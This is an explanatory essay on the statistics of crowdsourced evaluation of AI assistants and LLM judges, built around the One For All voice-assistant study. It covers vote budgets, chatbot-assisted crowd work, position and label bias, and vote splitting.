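Clarke and colleagues collected 1,600 votes on 320 questions, five per question. They could instead have asked one worker about each of 1,600 questions. Five votes give a better label, but more questions make it easier to tell two systems apart. A small calculation shows which effect is larger.

Suppose that each question has two replies, that system X truly picks the right one 80 percent of the time and system Y 70 percent, and that workers are right 70 percent of the time and favor neither system. If a label is right with probability *L*, a system that is right with probability *a* agrees with it at a rate of

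*aL* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *L*).

With one vote per question, *L* is 0.7 and the systems score 62 and 58 percent, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to four. With five votes, *L* is 0.84 and the gap is 6.7 points. But the same number of votes covers five times as many questions if each gets only one, which makes the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times smaller. A gap of four points on 1,600 questions is therefore as easy to detect as one of 8.9 points on 320. Because five votes per question give a gap of only 6.7 points, single votes make the difference between the systems easier to detect.

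The drawback is that both scores are far too low. That is acceptable for a researcher who wants to know which system is better, but 62 percent would badly mislead someone who wants to know how good X is. It also wouldn't show which questions had divided people.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They generated artificial ratings that resembled real ones, deliberately made one of two models slightly worse, and counted how often the better model scored higher. One simulation, based on ratings of toxic comments, used 2,500 ratings in total and scored the models against the most common human answer. The better model won 86 percent of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, 70 percent with five on each of 500, and 41 percent with 100 on each of 25. The simulated models also gave several answers per item, unlike an assistant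 that returns one reply, and the researchers could not afford to check the results with new ratings from people.

The best way to divide a budget between items and people changes if the aim is to find out how opinion is distributed. When the researchers scored models by how closely their spread of answers matched the human spread, the smallest budgets that could separate the two models had between 40 and 240 people rating each item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a similar difference for ratings on a numerical scale. Adding items helped most when they compared models by the number of items each won, and adding people helped most when they compared models by the average size of the error. Even with 1,000 items, comparing by average error took at least 25 ratings per item.

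Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual three to five raters per item are often insufficient. That number can be too small to show the range of opinion, but larger than necessary for ranking systems. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* also favors breadth when the aim is to cover many items. Spreading a fixed budget evenly did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings tested, but the result comes from three collections about emotion, so it may not hold elsewhere.

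All such calculations are too optimistic if they treat each vote as coming from a new person. In practice, one worker judges many questions and brings the same habits to each, so 1,600 votes from 50 workers give less information than 1,600 votes from 1,600 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking who rated what. On a dataset of toxic comments that workers had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One rating per item was still the best choice there, but on a dataset of chatbot conversations the best choice was 40 ratings per item. Single votes are therefore not always best, and a researcher should try both designs on pilot data if possible.

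### Workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can now use chatbots to save effort. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model, usually because of a typical AI style or suspiciously fast work. These signs are little help in detecting votes made with a chatbot, because a vote is a single click that has no writing style and takes hardly any time.

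Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 pieces of work. About 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1 percent of the work, and 21 people accounted for 64 percent of those cases. Just over half of the assisted work included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Researchers paid for nearly all the assisted work, including all 60 cases in which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision was recorded.

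The 1 percent figure may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. It would not hold for every platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Its checks flagged 8 percent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may be a sign of coordination and is another reason to doubt that distance makes workers independent.

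Some participants may be chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16 percent of the data from Mechanical Turk, the only platform tested with a worrying result. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the date for closing Mechanical Turk permanently, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. The votes in the One For All study seem to date from 2019, before either was a concern, but anyone repeating the study today would have to account for both.

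The effect of AI help on a majority vote depends on how often at least three of the five workers use it. If 8 percent of votes, spread at random, were AI-assisted, fewer than 0.5 percent of questions would have three or more assisted votes. If 83.7 percent of votes were assisted, 97 percent of questions would. At that higher rate, the gold label would mostly record a chatbot's choice, and a researcher who used it to test an LLM judge would be comparing one language model with another.

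Five such votes would also share their errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human raters and five language models judged the same 90 items from a pilot study in astronomy. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17, while pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, with two leading models from different companies at 0.60. Asking workers to use different chatbots would therefore not restore independence, and the Dawid-Skene method would tend to overestimate the workers' reliability because the models agree.

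### When workers cannot check the facts

Even five honest, careful workers can judge a response only by what they can see. If Adasa had told the driver who asked about running out of gas that the car could go 352 miles instead of 532, the workers would have had no reason to vote differently. Their votes establish only that the figure looks like an appropriate answer. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators can find errors difficult to detect, even though their annotators were not judging claims about a stranger's car, as Clarke and colleagues' workers were.

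The vote is still informative as a small opinion poll. Let *p* be the share of all such workers who would find reply A the most appropriate. If there are two replies and *p* = 0.6, a majority of five randomly drawn workers will choose A 68 percent of the time, by the same formula as before. More workers will give a better estimate of what the whole pool prefers, but the calculation doesn't use any facts about the car. The result also applies only to that pool of workers and those instructions, and a different pool could reverse it even if no one made a mistake.

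Sometimes a crowd contains knowledge that its majority lacks. Dumitrache and colleagues cite experiments with "surprisingly popular" answers, which are those that more people give than the crowd expects. Choosing these answers worked better than a majority vote on state capitals, trivia and the prices of artworks. If most people wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, those who know it is Canberra will often expect to be outvoted, so Canberra gets more votes than the crowd predicts. This method depends on some voters knowing the answer. None of them knows the answer to the driver's question, so a researcher would have to look at the fuel gauge to check whether 532 miles is correct.

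## Shuffling the order and hiding the source

Five workers who can't check a fuel gauge will all miss the same false figure, whichever assistant supplied it. Other errors depend on how the researcher presents the replies. A worker may pick a reply because it is at the top of the list, or because it comes from an assistant they already trust. Clarke and colleagues guarded against these biases by listing the replies in random order and leaving out the assistants' names. Both precautions take little effort, but neither removes the bias it targets.

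### How much the first place is worth

*Position bias* is the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in a list. Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, measured it while 640 Mechanical Turk workers chatted with language models. At each turn, the worker saw two or four responses in random order. With two responses, workers selected the first 55 percent of the time and the second 49 percent. With four, they selected each of the first two 34 to 35 percent of the time and each of the last two 28 percent. The figures total more than 100 percent because some workers could select several responses. Scaled to total 100 percent, the figures for two responses are 53 and 47 percent.

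Since the order was random, the responses in first place were no better on average than the rest. Liu and colleagues had also discarded every conversation in which the worker made the same selection at every turn, such as always choosing the first response, so the remaining bias came from workers who seemed to be doing the job properly.

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, found a smaller effect of position on simpler questions. They asked 586 Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The workers chose the top answer 52 percent of the time. The effect may be smaller because comparing two numbers takes less reading than comparing two replies. Another 587 workers saw the same layout, but the researchers described the top answer as the most popular,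 although they had picked it at random. These workers chose it 59 percent of the time.

Being listed first seems to help an answer more when the list is longer. Until August 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then switched to a random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the switch as a natural experiment. Users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random, and the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page.

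The largest effect comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which showed programmers two code suggestions from different language models, one above the other in random order. Users chose the top one 86 percent of the time. It was also slightly easier to choose, because pressing Tab accepted it, while the bottom one needed Shift and Tab together. Chi and colleagues doubted that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because they took a median of six seconds to accept the first suggestion and nine to accept the second. But six seconds is also long enough to read the first suggestion, find it good enough and ignore the second. A careful comparison would have slowed down these users, who wanted to get on with their program.

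### What shuffling changes

Suppose that replies A and B are equally good and that each worker picks whichever comes first with probability 0.55. If all five workers see A first, A wins the majority with probability

10(0.55)³(0.45)² + 5(0.55)⁴(0.45) + (0.55)⁵ = 0.59.

If a researcher listed the same assistant first for all 320 questions in a study, that assistant would receive about 190 gold labels and an equally good rival about 130.

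Now suppose each worker gets a fresh random order. Half the time A comes first and the worker picks it with probability 0.55, and half the time it comes second and the worker picks it with probability 0.45. Each worker therefore picks A with probability 0.5, and A wins the majority 50 percent of the time.

The workers are as biased as before. They still lean toward the top of the list, but the lean now helps A as often as it helps B. This makes the contest fair, at the cost of some accuracy when one reply really is better. A model from Burghardt and colleagues, slightly simplified, shows how much. Let *s* be the chance that a worker would pick A on merit, and let *b* be the chance that the worker takes the first reply regardless of quality. The worker picks A with probability

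*b* + (1 − *b*)*s* if A comes first, and (1 − *b*)*s* if A comes second.

With a random order, the average of the two is

*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*s*.

This is also the formula for a worker who tosses a coin with probability *b* and otherwise judges on merit, so shuffling makes a systematic advantage act like random clicking. The table shows the result when A is better and workers would pick it 70 percent of the time on merit.

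| Chance of picking the first of two equal replies | *b* | Chance that one worker picks the better reply after shuffling | Chance that a majority of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70% | 84% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 68% | 81% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 62% | 72% |
| 86% | 0.72 | 56% | 60% |

Once the order is random, a bias of the size that Liu and colleagues found does little harm, but one as large as Copilot Arena's leaves a majority of five not much better than a coin toss. More votes can make up for this, but detecting a small difference in quality takes 1/(1 − *b*)² times as many as it would without the bias. That is 1.2 times as many when workers pick the first of two equal replies 55 percent of the time, and about 13 times when they pick it 86 percent of the time. If the model holds for Copilot Arena, its 11,604 votes can detect a small difference about as well as 900 votes from people with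 no position bias.

A researcher who records the order can do better by estimating the advantage of being shown first and correcting for it, as sports statisticians do for home advantage. Chi and colleagues recorded which model was on top in each comparison, but their ranking formula has no term for position. Because the order was random, this omission favors no particular model, but it makes the models look closer in quality than they are.

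Position matters most when two replies are close in quality. With *b* = 0.1, showing everyone the worse reply first makes it win the vote only if fewer than about 56 percent of workers would have preferred the better one on merit. Burghardt and colleagues use their model to explain why people often choose the worse of two answers that differ little in quality. The order hardly matters when one reply answers the question and the other is "Sorry, I don't know that one".

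Liu and colleagues concluded that the bias could explain about six points of the difference between two models, and advised researchers to look for larger differences. That seems too cautious when the order is random. In 200 comparisons, chance would rarely put one model first more than 114 times. If workers picked the first of two equally good responses 55 percent of the time, a model that came first 114 times would win 50.7 percent of the comparisons and its rival 49.3, a gap of 1.4 points. A model would face the full bias only if it always came second.

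Clarke and colleagues say they randomized the order of the options, but not whether they drew a new order for each worker or one for each question. With one order per question, the effect of position would still even out over 320 questions, so no assistant's total would gain much. But individual gold labels would be less trustworthy, because position would have biased all five workers toward the same reply. When two replies were equally good, the label would go to the upper one 59 percent of the time. This matters to anyone who reuses the labels to test another system.

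### Balanced orders and repeated comparisons

When five workers each see two replies in a fresh random order, all five see the same order 1 time in 16. A researcher can prevent this by balancing the orders in advance, though five workers can't be divided evenly. If the replies are equally good and three workers see A first while two see B first, A wins the majority 52 percent of the time, which is close enough to fair for most purposes.

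Four replies have 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough to put each reply in each place once:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

This arrangement is called a Latin square. It suits four or eight workers better than five, since the fifth worker has to repeat one of the orders.

Balancing the order of responses, like shuffling it, does not remove a model's position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used a Latin square to test 17 language models on 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten possible responses that represented different groups of cultures. Without position bias, 10 percent of the choices of any given response would occur when it was listed first. For the response that represented Confucian Asia, the figure was 15.6 percent. *CCD-Bench* treats the overall effect of position as negligible and credits the design. The design did prevent any culture from gaining from its place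 in the list, but the models still mildly preferred the first response.

A third method is to show each pair in both orders. If response A wins both times, position can't explain the result. This is awkward with people, who may remember their first answer, so the researcher has to wait before showing the reversed pair or give it to someone else. An LLM judge makes this easy because it keeps no memory of earlier comparisons.

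LLM judges are often more swayed by order than people are. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that they kept the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8 percent of comparisons on average. They chose the first response both times in 15.0 percent of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2 percent. Other judges favor the second response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that were inconsistent when the order changed. It chose the second response both times in 794 of these and the first both times in only one. On a set of shuffled pairs in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60 percent of the time.

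The size of the bias also varies between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed each pair in both orders to 21 model judges and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50 percent. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. By the same measure, the workers who compared numbers of dots were 2 points from an even split, and the programmers who used Copilot Arena were 36 points from it. A researcher therefore has to test people and a model on the same task to know which is less biased.

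A small average bias can also hide large effects on individual items. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that score responses against written criteria. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias, switching from a fixed order in the scoring instructions to balanced orders put a different response in first place for 21 to 38 percent of the prompts. The paper still considers random shuffling enough if the aim is only to bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings overall.

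### Workers who always click the same place

Some position bias comes from workers who don't read the replies, and shuffling makes these workers easier to catch. If Alexa always came first, a worker who clicked the top reply every time might prefer Alexa. When the order is random, a preference for one assistant can't explain that pattern.

Liu and colleagues required at least ten turns per conversation. When two responses appear in random order, a worker with no preference for either position has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the first one ten times in a row, so deleting conversations where this happens removes few honest workers. But the rule catches only extreme cases. Someone who picks the first response 60 percent of the time will almost never do so ten times in a row. Distinguishing that habit from chance takes about 100 votes, and few workers judge that many items in one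 study.

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) offers a more refined method, which estimates how strongly each worker favors one side together with the quality of the items. It also limits the share of honest workers among those it flags. A researcher can then remove the flagged workers, or keep them and correct for their bias. Shuffling the order separately for each worker reduces the need for either step, because the remaining workers' preferences for one side cancel out.

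### Anchors that everyone sees

Liu and colleagues describe position bias as *anchoring*, the tendency to judge everything against the first piece of information one receives. On this view, a worker judges the other replies against the top one. Shuffling helps because different workers then start from different replies, but it can't help when the researcher shows everyone the same anchor.

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this kind of anchor on 77 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers read Reddit conversations and rated three chatbots' responses for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of them also saw a standard response with a value of 100 for each quality. Within each half, some workers rated both qualities on one screen and others rated one at a time, which made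 four conditions of 18 to 22 workers. The table shows the average rating and how well the workers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Condition | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities together, no anchor | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both qualities together, anchor | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One quality at a time, no anchor | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
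| One quality at a time, anchor | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The anchor moved the ratings toward 100 in both layouts, by 14 points in one and 8 in the other, and increased agreement in three of the four comparisons. The higher agreement may mean that the ratings improved, since an example with a known value helps people interpret a scale on which they can use any number. But workers who all move toward the same figure will also agree more, whether or not the figure is right. The experiment had no independent measure of quality that could separate these two explanations. It also always presented the number 100 together with the standard response, so either could have caused the effect.

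Agreement among crowd workers is weak evidence of quality when they have all seen the same cue, such as a sample answer in the instructions, a claim that a reply is popular, or a name attached to the reply.

### The same words under another name

Clarke and colleagues hid the assistants' names "to prevent selection bias". A worker who owns an Amazon speaker might trust Alexa or be tired of it, and either feeling could affect their vote. When people write some of the replies, as in Chorus and Evorus, workers may also rate a reply higher or lower because a machine wrote it.

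Researchers measure such prejudice by showing the same text under different labels. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice written by either a person or a language model. The researchers told 245 of them that people had written it and 255 that an AI had, regardless of who had actually written it. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The actual author mattered more, with the model's advice averaging 4.05 and people's advice 3.46 across both labels. If the two effects add up, accurate labels would have cut the model's lead from 0.59 points to 0.28.

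The effect seems to depend on what people are reading and what the label implies. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants rated poems 0.81 points higher when they believed that named poets had written them than when they believed an AI program had. In Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), however, 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label, and the label had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable they found it. They did estimate that the human-labeled stories had taken far longer to write. The poems came with poets' names, while the stories had only a generic human label, so part of the difference may come from the poets' reputations rather than dislike of AI.

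When every reply comes from a machine, a general prejudice against machines affects all of them alike, but a brand's reputation favors some over others. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the effect of brand names with language models as judges. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compared texts they had written, first under their true names and then under swapped ones. Claude's share of the preference votes fell from about 60 percent to 18.48 percent when its texts were labeled Gemini. As a judge, Gemini gave its own texts 11.32 percent of its votes under their true name and 51.35 percent when they were labeled Claude.

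Swings that large could decide almost any comparison, but crowd workers might react more or less strongly. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels swayed people more than they swayed language models when both had to spot faulty reasoning. Hiding the names is sensible either way, because it takes little effort and showing them could do a lot of harm.

Hiding the source removes good reasons for trusting a reply along with bad ones. In the One For All study, Adasa could read signals from the car and the other three assistants could not. A driver who sees two different figures for the remaining range therefore has good reason to believe the one from Adasa. Workers who don't know where the figures came from can only compare the wording.

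### Recognizing a hidden assistant

The wording of a reply can reveal which assistant wrote it, even when the name is hidden. Clarke and colleagues noticed that each assistant declined questions in a consistent way. Alexa would reply "I'm not sure" or "I don't have an opinion on that", Google Assistant was more apologetic, and Houndify would reply "Didn't get that!"

These phrases were common. Alexa declined or failed to understand about 30 percent of the 320 questions, Adasa 37 percent, Google Assistant 48 percent and Houndify 56 percent. That makes 546 replies, or 1.7 per question. A worker who judged a few dozen questions would have seen the same phrases repeatedly, and anyone who used Alexa or Google Assistant at home could have recognized them at once. Recognizing a refusal does little harm by itself, since hardly anyone votes for one, but it narrows down which assistants gave the remaining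 replies. If Google Assistant and Houndify have both declined, the other two replies must come from Alexa and Adasa, and the one that quotes the car's own fuel level is Adasa's.

This probably had little effect on the One For All results. Recognizing an assistant's voice influences a vote only if the worker has an opinion about that assistant. Most of the 19 participants in the laboratory test knew Alexa and Google Assistant, but only one had heard of Houndify and none had heard of Adasa. If the crowd workers were similar, reputation can't explain Adasa's 99 percent on cars. Loyalty is more likely to have affected close contests between Alexa and Google Assistant, such as the questions about dates, where each had 35 percent of the gold labels.

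Modern language models also have recognizable styles, but recognizing them takes practice. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) did little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine had written a piece of news, but *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect machine-written text accurately. Telling one model from another is a different skill, but it presumably also improves with exposure. A crowd of occasional users may therefore be practically unable to tell which model wrote a response, even when a crowd of enthusiasts can.

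People who can't identify the source still guess, and even a wrong guess can be associated with a different rating, as a label can. When participants in *Beauty Is Human* weren't told who wrote the poems, they identified the source of only 47.3 percent correctly. Yet for the same poem, those who thought a person had written it gave ratings 0.89 points higher than those who thought an AI had, a slightly larger difference than an explicit label produced. The guess may not have caused the rating, because participants rated the poems before judging the source and may have decided that anything they liked must be human. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the human-written text easier to read in only about 30 percent of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one.

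A researcher can remove some clues by giving all the replies the same format. Search Arena, a public site for comparing models that search the web, standardizes how they cite sources so that citation style doesn't reveal the model, according to Zhang's *LMArena* (2025), a profile of the company that runs the site. But the more a researcher edits the replies, the less the vote applies to what users would receive. Format was among the main reasons annotators in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study preferred different responses, so standardizing it also removes something people care about.

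### Blind votes on public websites

Public arenas need stricter rules than a paid study, because their visitors choose to be there and often have favorites. When Chiang and colleagues launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, they let visitors continue a conversation after the site had revealed the models' names, but analyzed only the votes cast before the names appeared. There were about 4,700 such votes in the first week.

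The site, now called Arena, still works this way. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear immediately after a visitor votes, and any later vote on the same models has no effect on the ranking. The site then draws a new anonymous pair. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count toward the ranking either. Copilot Arena revealed the names after each vote too, and gave users a history of their choices.

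Revealing the names rewards visitors for voting, since many want to know which model they preferred. It also trains them to recognize the models, because they learn after each vote which model wrote which response. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found that readers improve with this kind of feedback. Regular visitors get the most practice because they cast the most votes. A site could avoid this by revealing the names only at the end of a session, though fewer people might then vote.

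Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), such a model stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it, and the developer receives the results privately. If the model is later released, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes come in. A code name hides the brand from visitors who don't recognize the model's style, but the developer knows which model is its own. The rule about names depends only on what the site has displayed, so if a visitor recognizes a favorite model from its first sentence and votes for it, the vote still counts.

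## What choosing one best response leaves out

Even a fair vote has to produce a winner. The sample task in Clarke and colleagues' study asks "What is the current day?" and offers four replies:

- "Current day is Friday April 5th 2019"
- "It is Friday, April 5, 2019."
- "Didn't get that!"
- "Out of scope!"

Two of these replies give the same date, and few people asking for the date would care which they heard. But a worker can mark only one reply as best. If "It is Friday, April 5, 2019" wins the vote, the other reply with the correct date counts as wrong, along with "Didn't get that!"

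Of the study's 20 questions about dates, Alexa's reply was the gold label for seven, Google Assistant's for seven and Houndify's for six, giving them scores of 35, 35 and 30 percent. If these scores measured accuracy, all three assistants would usually get the date wrong. More likely, two or three of them often gave the right date for the same question, but only one reply could be the gold label. Clarke and colleagues warn in a note to their results that an assistant can give a feasible reply without winning the vote.

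### Scores that must add up to 100 percent

Each question has one gold label, and each gold label belongs to one assistant. If the four assistants hold *g*₁ to *g*₄ of the labels for *N* questions, then

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄ = *N*.

Their scores therefore add up to 100 percent and average 25 percent, however good or bad the four assistants are. An assistant can gain a label only if another loses one, so Google Assistant's score could fall because Alexa improved, even if Google Assistant gave the same replies as before.

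The scores also depend on which assistants are compared. If the researchers had left Houndify out, its six date labels would have gone to the other assistants, which would have looked more accurate even though their responses were the same.

One For All chooses among the assistants' replies, so its score is not part of this sum, but that score depends on the same labels. On dates, its best version agreed with the crowd on 11 questions, compared with seven for Alexa. If Alexa answered all 20 correctly, this lead doesn't mean that One For All gave more correct dates, and it may only reflect wording. The reply that begins "Current day is" repeats part of the question, so it could be closer to the question by One For All's measure, but people might find "It is Friday" more natural.

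### How five workers divide between equal replies

Suppose that *m* replies are equally good, that the rest are clearly worse, and that five workers each pick one of the good ones at random. By the binomial formula from the discussion of majority votes, the chance that some reply gets at least three votes is

(10(*m* − 1)² + 5(*m* − 1) + 1) / *m*⁴.

| Equally good replies | Some reply gets a majority | Some reply gets at least four votes | A particular good reply gets a majority |
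|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 14% | 21% |
| 4 | 41% | 6% | 10% |

When two replies are equally good, five workers still produce a majority, but chance decides the winner. If each worker picks at random, at least four of the five agree 38 percent of the time, so a lopsided vote on one question is weak evidence that the winner was better.

When five workers choose among three equally good replies, no reply gets a majority 37 percent of the time. The votes then always split two, two and one, so accepting the reply with the most votes doesn't help because two replies are tied. With four equally good replies, the votes split two, one, one and one 23 percent of the time, so just two workers decide which reply has the most votes.

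Discarding questions with split votes makes the assistants look more different from one another than they are. A vote is more likely to split when three or four assistants answered the question well than when only one or two did, so discarding these questions disproportionately removes those that several assistants answered well.

### The most a faultless system can expect

Now consider a system that always returns one of the best replies. Suppose that a share *s* of the questions has *m* equally good replies, that the gold label falls on one of them at random, and that every other question has one best reply, which the crowd identifies correctly. The system agrees with the crowd on all the questions with one best reply and on 1 in *m* of the others, so its expected score is

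(1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*.

If 40 percent of the questions have two equally good replies and the rest have one, a system that always picks a good reply, choosing at random between equally good ones, would be expected to score 0.6 + 0.2, or 80 percent. With three good replies to each of those questions, the expected score falls to 73 percent. The missing points look like errors, but a better system could recover them only by luck.

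One For All missed more than one in five of the car questions. Few car questions can have had two equally good replies, because Adasa won 99 percent of them, so One For All was not faultless. Yet its overall score of 70 percent is what a faultless system would score if 60 percent of all the questions had two equally good replies. The formula is more relevant to the 160 questions about other subjects. One For All agreed with the crowd on 100 of these, and a faultless system would be expected to do no better if three quarters of them had two equally good replies.

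The ceiling also varies by subject. One For All scored 85 percent on flights and 55 percent on dates. It may have been worse at dates, or more of the date questions may have had several good replies.

If labels were random, they would favor no faultless system over another, but people's tastes are not random. Suppose that 60 percent of workers slightly prefer "It is Friday" to "Current day is Friday". A majority of five workers will pick the preferred wording 68 percent of the time. The other wording then counts as wrong, and the gold label doesn't show that the preference was slight.

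Take two systems that always return a correct reply, one in the favored wording and the other in the less favored wording. If 40 percent of the questions offer this choice, the systems score as follows:

| Workers per question | Favored wording | Less favored wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 73% |
| 25 | 94% | 66% |
| Very many | 100% | 60% |

Here, adding workers makes the label a more reliable guide to what most people prefer, which widens the gap between two equally correct systems. The ranking can even favor a less accurate system. With five workers per question, a third system that used the favored wording but answered one question in ten incorrectly would score about 79 percent, six points more than the system that was always right but used the less favored wording.

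### How a near-copy changes the winner

The number of similar replies on the list can also decide the vote. Suppose one assistant gives the full date and another just says "Friday." If 60 percent of workers prefer the full date, a majority of five workers will choose it 68 percent of the time. Now suppose a third assistant gives the full date in slightly different words. The workers who prefer the full date split evenly between the two versions, so each worker has a 30 percent chance of picking each version and a 40 percent chance of picking "Friday."

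| Reply | Wins with two replies | Wins with three, if it needs a majority | Wins with three, if the most votes are enough and ties are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 68% | 16% | 28% |
| Full date, reworded | – | 16% | 28% |
| "Friday." | 32% | 32% | 45% |
| No winner | 0% | 36% | 0% |

No worker has changed their mind about "Friday." and it attracts no new votes, but it is now likely to win instead of lose. In a very large crowd it would almost certainly get the most votes, even though 60 percent of the workers would prefer either full date to it. This is *vote splitting*, which also happens in elections when two similar candidates divide their supporters and lose to a third.

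Choice theory, the study of how people choose among options, has a standard example of the same problem. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. According to an axiom the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The car and the red bus would therefore remain equally likely, and since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options would have a one-third chance. The commuter would then take a bus two thirds of the time instead of half. A real commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

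Under Luce's axiom, the two full dates would get 37.5 percent of the votes each and "Friday." would get 25 percent. The full date would keep its lead, but the share of workers choosing a full date would rise from 60 to 75 percent for no good reason. Real votes probably fall somewhere between this result and an even split of the original 60 percent, depending on how similar workers find the two full dates.

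In the One For All study, vote splitting would have hurt the general-purpose assistants most, because they often answered the same questions about the weather, the time and the date. The other assistants could rarely give answers similar to Adasa's about the car, so part of Adasa's lead in the overall total may come from being the only specialist.

Asking workers to rank all the replies would give more information, but it would not fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any method of combining rankings into a group ranking can let a third option change the order of two others, unless the method can override unanimous preferences or always matches one voter's ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to ratings on a fixed scale. If workers rate each reply on its own merits, adding a near-copy doesn't lower the original's rating.

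### The second round: rating the replies

Clarke and colleagues used such ratings to correct for the acceptable replies that their vote had ignored. In a second round, three workers rated each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), with 3 meaning acceptable. The researchers report that 87.19 percent of One For All's picks were acceptable or better, compared with 87.92 percent of the crowd's picks. One For All's picks differed from the crowd's on 30 percent of the questions but were rated acceptable or better about as often.

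Clarke and colleagues describe the sample inconsistently. They call it a random subset of their data with 20 jobs per domain, which would make 180 questions for the nine domains in their results, but they put the total at 320, the size of the whole test. They may have counted the car questions as eight separate subjects, which would give 16 groups of 20, but then the sample would not be a subset of the test.

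The percentages suggest that the total of 320 is right and that the researchers counted ratings rather than replies. No whole number of replies out of 180 or 320 gives 87.92 percent. But three ratings for each of 320 replies makes 960 ratings, of which 844 is 87.92 percent and 837 is 87.19 percent.

It matters which of the two they counted. If 837 of the ratings for One For All's picks were acceptable or better, 123 were not. Those 123 ratings could come from 41 replies that all three workers disliked, or from 123 replies that only one of the three disliked. The share of picks that at least two of the three workers accepted could therefore be anywhere from 81 to 100 percent.

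By the same counts, One For All's picks were almost as acceptable as the crowd's even where the two differed. When both chose the same reply, its ratings count equally for both, so the difference of seven ratings must come from the roughly 96 questions on which they chose differently. The agreement score treats all of One For All's picks on those questions as errors, although they received only seven fewer favorable ratings than the crowd's, out of about 288.

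Some of them were certainly errors. On the seven questions like "Can you explain LKA?", One For All returned a refusal when a proper answer was available. If the workers rated all seven refusals as unacceptable and the proper answers as acceptable, these questions alone would make a difference of 21 ratings. Since the total difference was only seven, One For All's other picks would then have to have done slightly better than the crowd's favorites.

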